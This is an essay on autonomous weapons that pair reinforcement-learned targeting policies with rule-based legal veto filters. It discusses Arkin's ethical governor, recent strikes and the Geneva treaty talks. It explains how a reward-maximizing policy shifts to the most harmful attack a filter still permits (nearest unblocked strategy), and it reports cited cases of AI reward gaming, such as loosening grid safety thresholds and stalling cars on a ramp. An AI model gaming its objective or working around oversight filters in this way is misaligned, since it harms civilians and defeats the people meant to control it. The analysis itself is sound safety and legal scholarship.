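# Learned Targeting Policies and Legal Veto Filters

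## What a learned targeting policy and a legal veto filter are

A learned targeting policy is a rule that a computer acquires through training. It turns what a weapon system observes into a proposed attack or a decision to hold fire. A legal veto filter is a separate set of fixed rules that checks each proposal against the laws of war and blocks those it classifies as unlawful. Some autonomous weapon designs combine the two. The US military defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once active, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to a 2024 US submission to the United Nations.

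In such a design, the trained policy supplies speed and tactical skill, and the written filter is meant to keep the attacks lawful. But the system can still choose a lawful attack that the commander would never have wanted, and that risk depends heavily on what the training rewarded.

### Policies, rewards and what commanders want

In machine learning a policy is a mapping from situations to actions; the word has nothing to do with government policy. Engineers often train one by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score. The program tries an action, usually in a simulator, gets back a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Then it tries again, perhaps millions of times. The training pushes the policy toward the largest expected total reward,

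E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At no point does anyone have to show the program the right action. The score is all the instruction it gets.

The intended objective is everything designers and commanders want from the weapon, including the harms they want it to avoid. The reward is their attempt to put that objective into numbers, and it can leave things out. Suppose the reward is only one point for each enemy vehicle disabled. Attack A disables four vehicles on an open road. Attack B disables five as they cross a bridge, but also destroys the bridge and the pipe that carries a town's water. A commander who would give up one vehicle to keep the water running prefers A. But B earns five points and A earns four, so training moves the policy toward B.

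A reward like this is a misspecified objective, meaning it ranks some actions differently from the intended objective. The policy in the example is good at the task it trained on, and better training would only make it choose B more reliably. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

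International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places three duties on anyone who plans an attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Precautions require them to do what is feasible to verify targets and to choose means and targets that reduce civilian harm. An expert group working under a UN weapons treaty wrote all three into its working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), as conditions for using an autonomous weapon. A later text has replaced that draft.

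Some of this is easier to turn into code than the rest. A program can compare a location with a list of protected sites. Proportionality requires weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Some precautions also require comparing an attack with others the commander could have ordered. The information behind an attack can also be wrong or become outdated. An Outlook India explainer on autonomous weapons mentions a misidentified vehicle, civilians who enter the area, and a person whose status changes before the weapon strikes.

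Depending on the facts, a commander who judged the bridge important enough might lawfully order attack B. The law may therefore allow the attack that the reward wrongly favors.

### Propose, then veto

The two-part design runs in a short cycle. Sensors and recognition software build a description of the situation, the policy proposes an action, and the veto filter tests that action against its rules. If the action satisfies every rule, the weapon carries it out. If it breaks any rule, the filter blocks it, and the system must do something else, such as hold fire, call an operator, or propose another action. The permitted set is the set of actions the filter would allow in a given situation. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, developed the best-known version of this design in the 2000s and called it an ethical governor.

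Engineers have good reasons to like this arrangement. A lawyer can read a written rule and object to it, whereas a trained policy may consist of millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a legal rule. Testers can give the filter thousands of invented cases with agreed answers and count its errors without running the policy. The team can also retrain the policy without changing the rules. For engineers, the main advantage is that the argument for lawfulness does not depend on what the policy has learned. If the rules and the facts that reach them are correct, the filter blocks every unlawful proposal.

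The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because the filter usually has to rely on recognition software to tell whether a building is a barracks or a school. That software is also trained, and its errors can pass straight through the rules. Even with perfect facts, the filter receives only a proposed action and a description of the situation. It does not receive the reward, and it has no rule about what the policy's goals should be. In the bridge example, it would check whether attack B is lawful and record the result in its veto log, which lists what it refused and what it allowed. That check would not reveal that the reward lacks a term for the water supply.

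### What armed forces use now

News reports use the term "AI weapons" for very different machines, whose software performs different parts of an attack. Recognition software labels things in an image, for example as a "truck". Ranking software puts candidate targets in order for someone to examine. Other software selects the action, including whether to strike, what to strike and how. A recognition program typically learns from examples that come with correct answers, so its makers can count its mistakes. A policy trained by reinforcement learning learns from a reward that scores the consequences of its actions, so if the reward is wrong, a harmful choice can be scored as a success.

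Most publicly documented military AI recognizes or ranks possible targets. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 7, 2023 and the end of 2025. According to Outlook India, Israel says that human analysts identify the targets, authorized officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. The Pentagon's Maven, also a decision-support tool, began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video and grew into a system that helps staff handle possible targets.

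Other software steers drones toward their targets. Mother Jones notes that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes over for the last 500 meters of the approach. In June 2026, Ukraine's defense ministry described a new generation of interceptor drones that fly most of an interception themselves after an operator picks the target and gives the command.

Weapons that pick their own targets are not new either. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry, lists the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome among them. Both can engage incoming threats faster than a person could follow, and Iron Dome judges an object by features such as its direction and speed. People often sort weapons by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but according to the entry, the last two differ only in degree, since a commander can always switch a sentry gun off. In March 2026,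 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still described lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development, and not prohibited by US policy.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone dived toward a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone toward the station and that it had then selected its final target by itself, probably the propane tanks. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet, reported this in its summary of a New York Times investigation.

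Their evidence is fairly strong, though it all comes from one side of the war. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and it had a camera but no antenna for an operator's commands. As the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita points out in *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a missing antenna alone would prove little, because a drone can also fly a preprogrammed route. The software is stronger evidence. Investigators found an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer on board, with terrain images for navigation and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognize and attack. Reporters photographed the same module in two other drones that had failed to explode, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of this. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst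 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the newspaper that, if the findings hold, this was the first documented case of civilians dying in a Russian attack by a self-targeting AI drone of this type.

Drones like this one usually train on thousands of images until they can recognize broad categories such as "military truck" or "person", according to the International Business Times, in *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the system to reporters as a preprogrammed tool that had trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. Most reinforcement learning also takes place in simulators, but tracking an object is a different skill from deciding which attack is worth making. On this account, people listed the things to attack and the software found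 one. The case is evidence of what happens when a machine makes the final selection, but it is little evidence about misspecified objectives, because the drone seems to have gone after roughly what its makers had trained it to go after.

Ukraine's former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that the country is running its own tests in Crimea of systems that select targets independently. The tests have caused no reported deaths so far.

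None of these accounts describes a fielded targeting policy trained by reinforcement learning, or a legal veto filter placed over one. That is weak evidence that no such weapon exists, because armed forces disclose little. The Turkish news site Anews notes in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in a given attack. The widely repeated 2023 story of an Air Force drone that attacked its operator came from a colonel's thought experiment. Claims about the design therefore rest on theory, simulation, flight tests, safety filters in other machines and the record of human targeting staffs.

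### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On September 4, 2026, its expert group adopted a report containing non-binding elements of a possible international instrument. The report characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, resulting in loss of life. Aurel Sari observes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this wording could cover a loose network of sensors and analysis software, parts of which might then need the legal review that states must conduct for new weapons.

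According to a UN transcript, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the passage classifies systems by what they can do, regardless of their designers' purpose. A system falls into the category if staff specify only a class of targets and the system determines which members to attack. On that reading, a veto filter would not take a weapon out of the category, because a filter is not a human operating the system.

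The report also affirms that humanitarian law applies and that compliance requires human judgment and control. Human Rights Watch, in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), lists references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the deletions from earlier drafts, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

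States then set out their positions at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the UN's transcript for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wanted negotiations at once. It warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law and that another round of discussion would settle nothing. South Africa and Panama also called for a negotiating mandate, and Switzerland sought a legally binding instrument, perhaps with some non-binding parts. Russia replied, in effect, that the law already exists. It saw no convincing case for further restrictions, argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Türkiye had already stated that the group's work should not become a step toward a binding treaty. India asked for more time to deliberate and for rules that would not stigmatize the technology.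 France could accept negotiations but would also accept less. China and the United Kingdom spoke mainly of a mandate that everyone could support.

The review conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 20 and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, Khaama Press reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters. The conference decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. It agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The expert group may still recommend making the result a binding protocol, as Anews explains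 in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, but the Red Cross said in an ICRC statement (2026) that it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

Both camps accept that distinction, proportionality and precautions already bind whoever uses these weapons. They disagree about whether those general duties are enough once a machine selects the target. At the preparatory meeting, France listed unresolved issues that bear directly on learned policies: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's freedom to change its own mission parameters, and technical requirements for testing. The United States also described the review of modifications as unsettled. Every round of retraining modifies a learned policy, and states have not yet agreed when a modification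 calls for a new review.

A weapon's veto filter could apply all three duties correctly while its targeting policy has a misspecified objective. This raises two questions. When the filter blocks the policy's unlawful proposals, do the policy's choices shift to attacks that are lawful but do needless harm? And can the filter, or anyone who reads its veto log, detect that the objective is wrong?

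## How a legal veto filter reaches its verdict

A veto filter's computation determines what it can detect. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is among the most fully described examples. Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype in 2009, with funding from the US Army Research Office. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's behavior and the hardware that carries it out, so every lethal action has to pass through it.

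### From proposal to verdict

Each time the control software proposes an attack, the governor converts data from the robot's sensors and databases into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the mission area" or "the target is close to a hospital". It then tests these statements against its constraints.

Each constraint is a record containing a logical condition, a plain-language description, the legal source, an on/off switch, and a label that marks it as a prohibition or an obligation. One prohibition in the prototype protects cultural property. Its condition becomes true when the system has identified a target near a cultural landmark. Prohibitions come from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement, which are a mission's orders about when to use force. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement. Changing a stored law of war requires a two-key permission.

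The governor permits an attack *a* only if four conditions hold:

- λ ≥ τ, where λ is the system's certainty about what the target is and τ is the minimum for the mission;
- every active prohibition is false;
- at least one active obligation is true;
- h(a) ≤ H(m), where h(a) is the expected collateral damage and H(m) is the most that the rules allow at military necessity m.

The governor holds fire by default because the obligation test blocks any attack that no order requires, even a lawful one. But a broad order, such as one to engage all enemy convoys, satisfies the test for a whole class of targets.

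The prototype checks proportionality with a small table. People rank the military necessity of a target from 1 to 5, and the table gives the worst category of collateral damage that each rank can justify. Rank 1 allows none, rank 2 allows low damage, and ranks 3 and 4 allow medium damage. Rank 5 allows the highest category, so the table blocks nothing at that rank and only the prohibitions still apply. Arkin's group called these values hypothetical.

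The governor can also change an attack. It starts with the most effective weapon available, tries every release position that would destroy the target, discards those that break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm. If that harm is too high for the target's rank, it moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. Arkin wanted this step to reflect the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires attackers to aim at a legitimate target and make a real effort to spare civilians. The published procedure falls a little short of that because it stops at the first weapon with an acceptable result, even if a less effective weapon might have done less harm.

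If no acceptable version of the attack exists, the governor suppresses it and the robot resumes its mission. The operator and the planning software receive a message identifying the violated constraint, and the software can then propose something else.

### Two simulated missions

Arkin's group tested the prototype in a simulator, with an unmanned aircraft on a fixed route. In one scenario, the aircraft detected enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside an authorized zone, and the control software proposed an attack. The database listed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition on striking near such landmarks evaluated to true and the governor suppressed the attack.

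In the other scenario, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition ruled out the attack itself, and an order required it. The governor then searched for a release position, rejected those that would damage the hospital or the apartments, and found one that would spare both. It permitted an attack from that position even though people in the taxi might die, because the target's rank allowed limited civilian harm.

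These runs show that the logic works when the facts are right. They don't measure how often the facts would be right, because the simulator supplied them and the researchers assumed that accurate identification would one day be possible. The runs also didn't test the filter against a learned policy. The control software followed a fixed instruction to attack every enemy it identified, and Arkin's group expected that a real system would have ethical limits in that software as well.

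### Why Arkin thinks a machine could do better

Arkin compares such a robot with human soldiers, some of whom commit war crimes out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, and does not claim it would be perfect. A soldier under fire may shoot at an unclear figure to stay alive. A robot has no life to protect, so its orders can require it to wait until it is certain, even if the enemy destroys it first. It has no dead friends to avenge either. People can also inspect its rules in advance and, after each refusal, look up which rule applied.

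The claim about self-defense holds only if the rest of the design is consistent with it. If engineers train the policy with a reward that subtracts points when the vehicle is lost, the policy may learn to shoot early to protect the vehicle, much like the behavior Arkin hoped to remove. The governor would stop those early shots only when they broke one of its rules or fell below the certainty threshold.

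### Later designs

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, took the steps that NATO staffs follow when planning an attack and wrote the legal tests in those steps as formulas. Their system has two parts. The first, which may use machine learning, lists the available attacks, predicts what each might cause, and scores the results for military advantage and civilian well-being. The second applies explicit legal rules to those scores, so an investigator can later find out why an attack passed.

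Since nobody knows the outcome of an attack in advance, the model uses averages. For an attack d in a situation s, the expected score is

E[v | s, d] = Σ p(r | s, d) · v(r),

where the sum runs over the possible results r, p is the probability of each result, and v is its score. An initial filter removes attacks aimed directly at civilians or other unlawful targets. The remaining attacks then face a proportionality test, two tests that compare options with one another, a check against weapons treaties, and a check that the attack achieves enough of what the commander wants. If several attacks survive, the model ranks them by military advantage.

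That ranking can put the more harmful attack first. Suppose one attack scores 10 for advantage and 2 for harm, and another scores 5 and 1. Both have the same ratio of advantage to harm, so they fare the same under the legal tests, but the model ranks the first attack higher even though it does twice the harm.

The proportionality formula also appears to contain a mistake. Zurek and colleagues define p in prose as the ratio that separates excessive harm from acceptable harm, so an attack should pass when expected harm divided by expected advantage is at most p. The printed inequality instead requires the advantage to be at most p times civilian well-being, so a larger military advantage would make an attack harder to justify. This somewhat supports Arkin's point about inspection, since a reader can catch the mistake with a line of algebra, but it would be much harder to find inside a trained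 network. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), an earlier paper by Zurek, Kwik, van Engers and a fourth researcher, describes an experimental check of a compliance system of this kind.

Emery Neufeld and colleagues applied written norms to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, though in the video game Pac-Man. Their "normative supervisor", published in 2021, uses a version of deontic logic, a formal logic of obligations, permissions and prohibitions, in which one rule can override another. The trained policy goes after ghosts because eating them earns points. The researchers added a norm against eating ghosts, and the supervisor removed the moves that would break it before the policy chose among the rest. When every move would break some norm, the supervisor selected the least serious violation. Arkin's governor avoids that situation because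 its prohibitions always outrank its obligations and the robot can always hold fire.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes the most recent proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which covers AI agents of every kind, from company software to weapons. In its military version, officers would write the rules of engagement, the mission plan and the commander's intent as executable clauses. Before each act, a component called the legal interlock would apply these clauses and allow the act, deny it, or escalate it to a named commander. The clauses would be on board before launch, so the interlock could work without a radio link. The weapon's authority would lapse outside a set area, period and class of targets. Unauthorized retraining could also end that authority, which is one possible answer to the question states left open in Geneva about modified systems.

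This design goes further than the others by including the commander's intent. The filter would then contain part of the intended objective, but only the part that someone thought of and managed to write as a clause. In the bridge example, the filter would block attack B if an officer had written that the town's water supply must survive. The architecture is still a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions.

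### What a wrong input does

All the military designs apply exact rules to imprecise information. Errors in that information can change the verdict in either direction, but the dangerous ones make an unlawful attack look lawful.

| Estimate | Where it enters | What a dangerous error does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the target | Certainty threshold and distinction | A civilian building counts as a military objective, and every later test starts from that mistake |
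| Protected places nearby | Prohibitions | A hospital missing from the map leaves the prohibition false |
| Civilians present | Proportionality | An undercount makes excessive harm look acceptable |
| Military value | Necessity rank or advantage score | An inflated value raises the amount of harm that the rules allow |
| Effects of the weapon | Predicted results and choice of release position | People outside the predicted area are missing from the calculation |

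A certainty threshold helps only if the certainty figure is accurate. If recognition software reports 95% confidence for a group of targets but is right about only 80% of them, one in five of the targets that pass a 95% threshold will be wrong. Another weakness of the model by Zurek and colleagues is that it leaves out results whose probability falls below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 5%, the sum would omit a 3% chance of killing 200 people, which amounts to six expected deaths.

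### The school in Minab

A US strike in Iran shows how far the effects of one wrong entry can spread. On February 28, 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. By mid-October, the Pentagon had not released the report of its inquiry, and officials planned to hold it until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most public information about its findings therefore comes from unnamed officials.

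The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that US records listed the school's site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which it had once been. Walls had separated the school from the neighboring base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the targeting database. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) adds that staff reviewed the building several more times and nobody corrected the entry.

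The old classification went into Maven along with other possible targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists had once taken staff hours, but Maven cut much of the work to minutes. Some personnel at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected the software to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work.

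The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack. The strike is therefore evidence about bad inputs in human targeting practice, not about learned policies or their rewards.

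But several legal tests give little extra protection when they all depend on one database entry. If a veto filter had checked the strike against the same database, it would have counted the target as a military facility and found no breach of the prohibition on attacking schools, because the record contained no school. The civilian harm estimate would have described a naval base, so the attack would probably have passed the proportionality test too, and the veto log would have shown an ordinary approval.

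The data check in the Autonomy Under Law Architecture might not have helped either. It verifies where a piece of intelligence came from and whether anyone has altered it, and this entry was genuine. The Los Angeles Times' *Outdated intel likely led U.S. to carry out deadly strike* (2026) traces the target coordinates to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service.

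A rule that refused any target unless someone had recently compared new imagery with the file would have had a better chance of blocking this one. It would turn part of the duty of precautions into code. UN investigators faulted the United States on that duty, concluding that it had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. The rule would also take time and staff. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

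Learning from a wrong approval also requires staff. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (Cohen, 2026) reports that by early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence again. A US official told Cohen that a separate inquiry was meant to replace that stage.

### Can proportionality be a number?

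Even with perfect information, a filter would need to decide how much civilian harm is too much. Many lawyers doubt that any formula can do this, because lives and military gains have no common unit. Zurek and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but that it is unclear whether a farmer's death is less grave than a health worker's, or whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with guests inside. If the enemy's high command met in one of those buildings, reasonable commanders could disagree about whether to attack.

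Zurek and colleagues reply that the law does not require people to set an exact exchange rate between military advantage and civilian harm either. A commander has to estimate both beforehand and reach a judgment that is not unreasonable. Few commanders could explain how much weight they gave to each additional officer killed or waiter injured. Armed forces already do part of the calculation numerically, using software to forecast civilian harm when they have time to plan an attack. For the rest, Zurek and colleagues suggest either a formula or a model trained on examples scored by people. They concede that this scoring is the most controversial part of their design, and they leave open the option of having a commander do it.

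I find the reply convincing against the claim that no number is possible.

Anyone who orders or refuses an attack has weighed harm against advantage, and a large set of such decisions would show roughly how much harm people accept for a given advantage. This argument is weaker against the objection that a filter's designers choose their numbers before they know the circumstances, while a commander judges the attack at hand. Arkin's table addresses this objection by letting people rank the target for each mission, but the outcome then depends heavily on the ranking. For example, moving a target from rank 2 to rank 3 raises the permissible damage from low to medium.

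The scale used to score civilian well-being also affects which attack ranks higher. Zurek and colleagues describe well-being as inversely proportional to harm. Taken literally, this means an attack that kills three people scores 1/3, or about 0.33. An attack with even odds of killing one person or 99 kills 50 people on average, but its expected score is about 0.51, so it ranks as better for civilians. Averaging the deaths directly would remove this error, though one certain death would then count the same as a 1% chance of a hundred.

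The law allows reasonable commanders to disagree, but a filter needs a single cutoff. For some target, they might draw the line anywhere between two and six expected civilian deaths. Setting the filter at two would block attacks that many of them would order, while raising it to six would permit attacks that many would refuse. Someone has to choose the cutoff before anyone uses the weapon, and the commander who uses it remains legally responsible for the result.

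## What happens to the choice when the best-scoring action is blocked

A veto filter only determines which attacks the system may not carry out. The policy still relies on its reward to choose among the rest.

### The same ranking over fewer options

For a situation s, let X(s) be the set of all actions open to the policy, P(s) the permitted set, and R(s, a) the total reward the policy can expect after taking action a. Without a filter, a perfectly trained policy picks

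a* = arg max R(s, a), for a in X(s),

where "arg max" means the action with the highest value. With a filter, it picks

a′ = arg max R(s, a), for a in P(s).

The filter changes only the set of actions the policy can choose from. If one permitted attack scores higher than another under the reward, it still does after engineers add the filter, even if any commander would reverse the order.

This result doesn't depend much on how engineers connect the policy and the filter. The Pac-Man supervisor removed forbidden moves before the policy chose, while Arkin's governor rejects a proposal and lets the control software try again. Either way, a policy that maximizes its reward takes the best-scoring permitted action. Theorems about runtime shields support a similar conclusion for policies that learn under a filter. A design that always held fire after a refusal would avoid the substitution in that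 decision, but a policy trained with such a filter could learn to propose the permitted attack first.

In this example, each of five options has a reward R, which also stands for military advantage, and an expected civilian harm H. The intended value is R − H, so the reward's only fault is that it omits the harm. The filter permits an option when H is at most R. The numbers are fictional, and the filter's rule is not the legal test.

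| Option | Reward R | Civilian harm H | Filter's verdict | Intended value R − H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | Refused | −4 |
| B | 9 | 9 | Permitted | 0 |
| C | 8 | 2 | Permitted | 6 |
| D | 3 | 0 | Permitted | 3 |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 | Permitted | 0 |

The policy picks A without the filter and B with it, although the intended choice is C. The filter helps, since expected harm falls from 14 to 9 and the intended value rises from −4 to 0. But B is still no better than holding fire under the intended objective, and C would have cut the harm to 2 with one point less reward.

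B also lies exactly on the filter's limit, where H equals R. This would be common with many more options, because the best-scoring permitted attack tends to lie at or near the limit whenever slightly more harm brings slightly more reward.

### Nearest unblocked strategy

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described this pattern for AI systems in general in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. If programmers add a penalty that rules out the action an AI considers best, the next-best action may be a very similar one that narrowly avoids the penalty.

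In one example, an AI has the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers penalize that. It switches to cocaine, and they penalize every drug on the official schedules. It then looks for a new, unlisted drug. After later patches, it plans to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign that persuades people to take it voluntarily. Each patch blocks a plan without changing the goal that made the plan attractive.

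Yudkowsky expects this when three conditions hold: the system searches for actions that achieve a goal, the domain has too many alternatives for anyone to list, and the designers cannot state exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, because a person can ban the center square and check that no other square plays the same role. Chess doesn't meet the third, because its rules define a win.

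A targeting policy trained on a reward meets the first condition, and the difficulty of weighing lives against military advantage suggests that it meets the third. Whether it meets the second depends on the weapon. A system that chooses among targets, times and means of attack across a city has many neighboring options, while a ship's gun that can only shoot at an incoming missile or hold fire has almost none.

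The formula above selects the permitted action with the highest reward. That action doesn't have to resemble the refused one, but it often does. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, explains why in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. The system chose the banned action because it scored well, so similar actions probably score well too. He imagines a cleaning robot that rushes and breaks a white vase. When its programmers forbid it to break white vases, it breaks a blue one, and when they forbid that too, it breaks a red one.

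Armstrong suggests treating such patches as examples that could teach the robot the general rule against breaking vases. He leaves open whether this would extend to very different rules, such as one against imprisoning children, and whether the robot might learn to manipulate people instead.

The laws of war are mostly broad. The ban on attacking civilians covers every kind of weapon and every kind of civilian, so a policy can't get around it by changing a detail of the attack. The proportionality rule leaves more room because it permits a range of civilian harm that depends on the military advantage. A policy can move to the harmful end of that range without breaking the rule.

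Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, largely agreed with Yudkowsky but drew a different lesson. He thought that building a system to maximize something and using ad hoc penalties to rule out bad solutions looked doomed for many reasons, so reasonable people would work on other designs. That is little reassurance here, because a reward-maximizing policy with a separate legal filter is close to the design he expected people to avoid.

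Yudkowsky advised letting an AI choose only among kinds of action that people have actively approved. Arkin's obligation test partly imposes this limit, but under a broad order the policy can still choose badly among the attacks the order covers.

### Rewards that leave out something people value

The reward in the five-option example omits civilian harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a machine optimizes an incomplete objective like this as far as it can. In the paper's model, people care about L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The machine receives a fixed objective that depends on only some of the L attributes.

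If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to improve an attribute in its objective and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

Their main theorem concerns how much people lose. For any level of utility u, however low, the machine eventually pushes people's utility to u or below, provided that certain conditions hold:

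- For every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough for its loss to outweigh the gains elsewhere.
- The machine pushes its objective all the way to its upper limit, or without end if it has none.

One of their illustrations is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores can total at most 100. The best balance is 5 for each, or 20 in total. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no score can fall below zero, the optimum is about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others, or only 14.1 in total.

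A veto filter sets a floor for some of the omitted attributes. Civilian safety can fall only as far as the rules allow, so the theorem's unlimited loss does not follow for anything the filter reliably protects. The result about minimums is still a concern, because optimizing for reward can push a protected attribute down to its floor. In the example, Option B is at that floor. Things that commanders value but no rule protects, such as a bridge their own troops will need next week, have no such floor.

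The theorem also depends on a conflict between attributes. If the attack with the highest reward in a given situation is also the least harmful, leaving harm out of the reward does not make the choice worse.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that there are too many possible failures for designers to list in advance, though designers can usually patch any single failure once they know about it. In one of their examples, a coding agent for an electricity grid is rewarded for preventing outages. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them.

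Their theorem gives a lower bound on how much a safe reward must convey:

I ≥ D / p.

Here I is the amount of information the reward contains about the designers' real preferences, p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, and D is larger when optimizing an arbitrary reward leads to worse results. In an open-ended world p is tiny, so the bound is enormous. For a weapon choosing among a few options, p could be close to 1, which would make the bound much smaller. The basic version of the theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which is rarely true. The theorem is therefore a better argument about very capable general agents than about a narrow targeting policy.

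### What happens as policies become more capable

Greater capability can worsen the effects of a misspecified objective. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards, trained policies of different sizes on them, and scored each policy with a second reward representing the real goal.

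In five of the nine cases, larger models did worse on the real goal. In four of those five, the decline was abrupt because the policy switched to a different kind of behavior at a certain model size. One policy controlled some of the cars merging onto a highway and was rewarded for average speed, although the real goal was short commutes. Smaller models merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp so that nobody on the highway had to brake. Average speed went up, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck. The simulation had no veto filter, but one that checked only for collisions would not have blocked a stationary car.

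In most of the environments, the flawed rewards had a clear positive correlation with the real goal, even when optimizing them did damage. A reward can therefore look sound on ordinary behavior and still rank the wrong action highest.

The other four rewards caused no such decline as models grew. For example, a reward in the Atari game for surviving while shooting as little as possible worked well, because more skillful policies survived longer and collected more points. However, one of the four, which put too little weight on smooth movement, eventually did damage when training ran longer.

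This rise and fall is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested for it in thousands of small artificial decision problems by pairing a true reward with a flawed one and increasing the pressure to optimize the flawed one. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments.

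In the five-option example, the average intended value also rises and then falls as optimization gets stronger. Suppose the policy picks each permitted option with a probability proportional to e^(R/α), where a smaller α means stronger optimization. Karwowski and colleagues used a similar rule. When α is very large, all four permitted options are equally likely and the average is 2.25. At α = 5, the average rises to about 2.5 because the policy picks C more often and holds fire less often. At α = 1, it drops to about 1.6. As α approaches zero, the policy almost always picks B and the average approaches 0.

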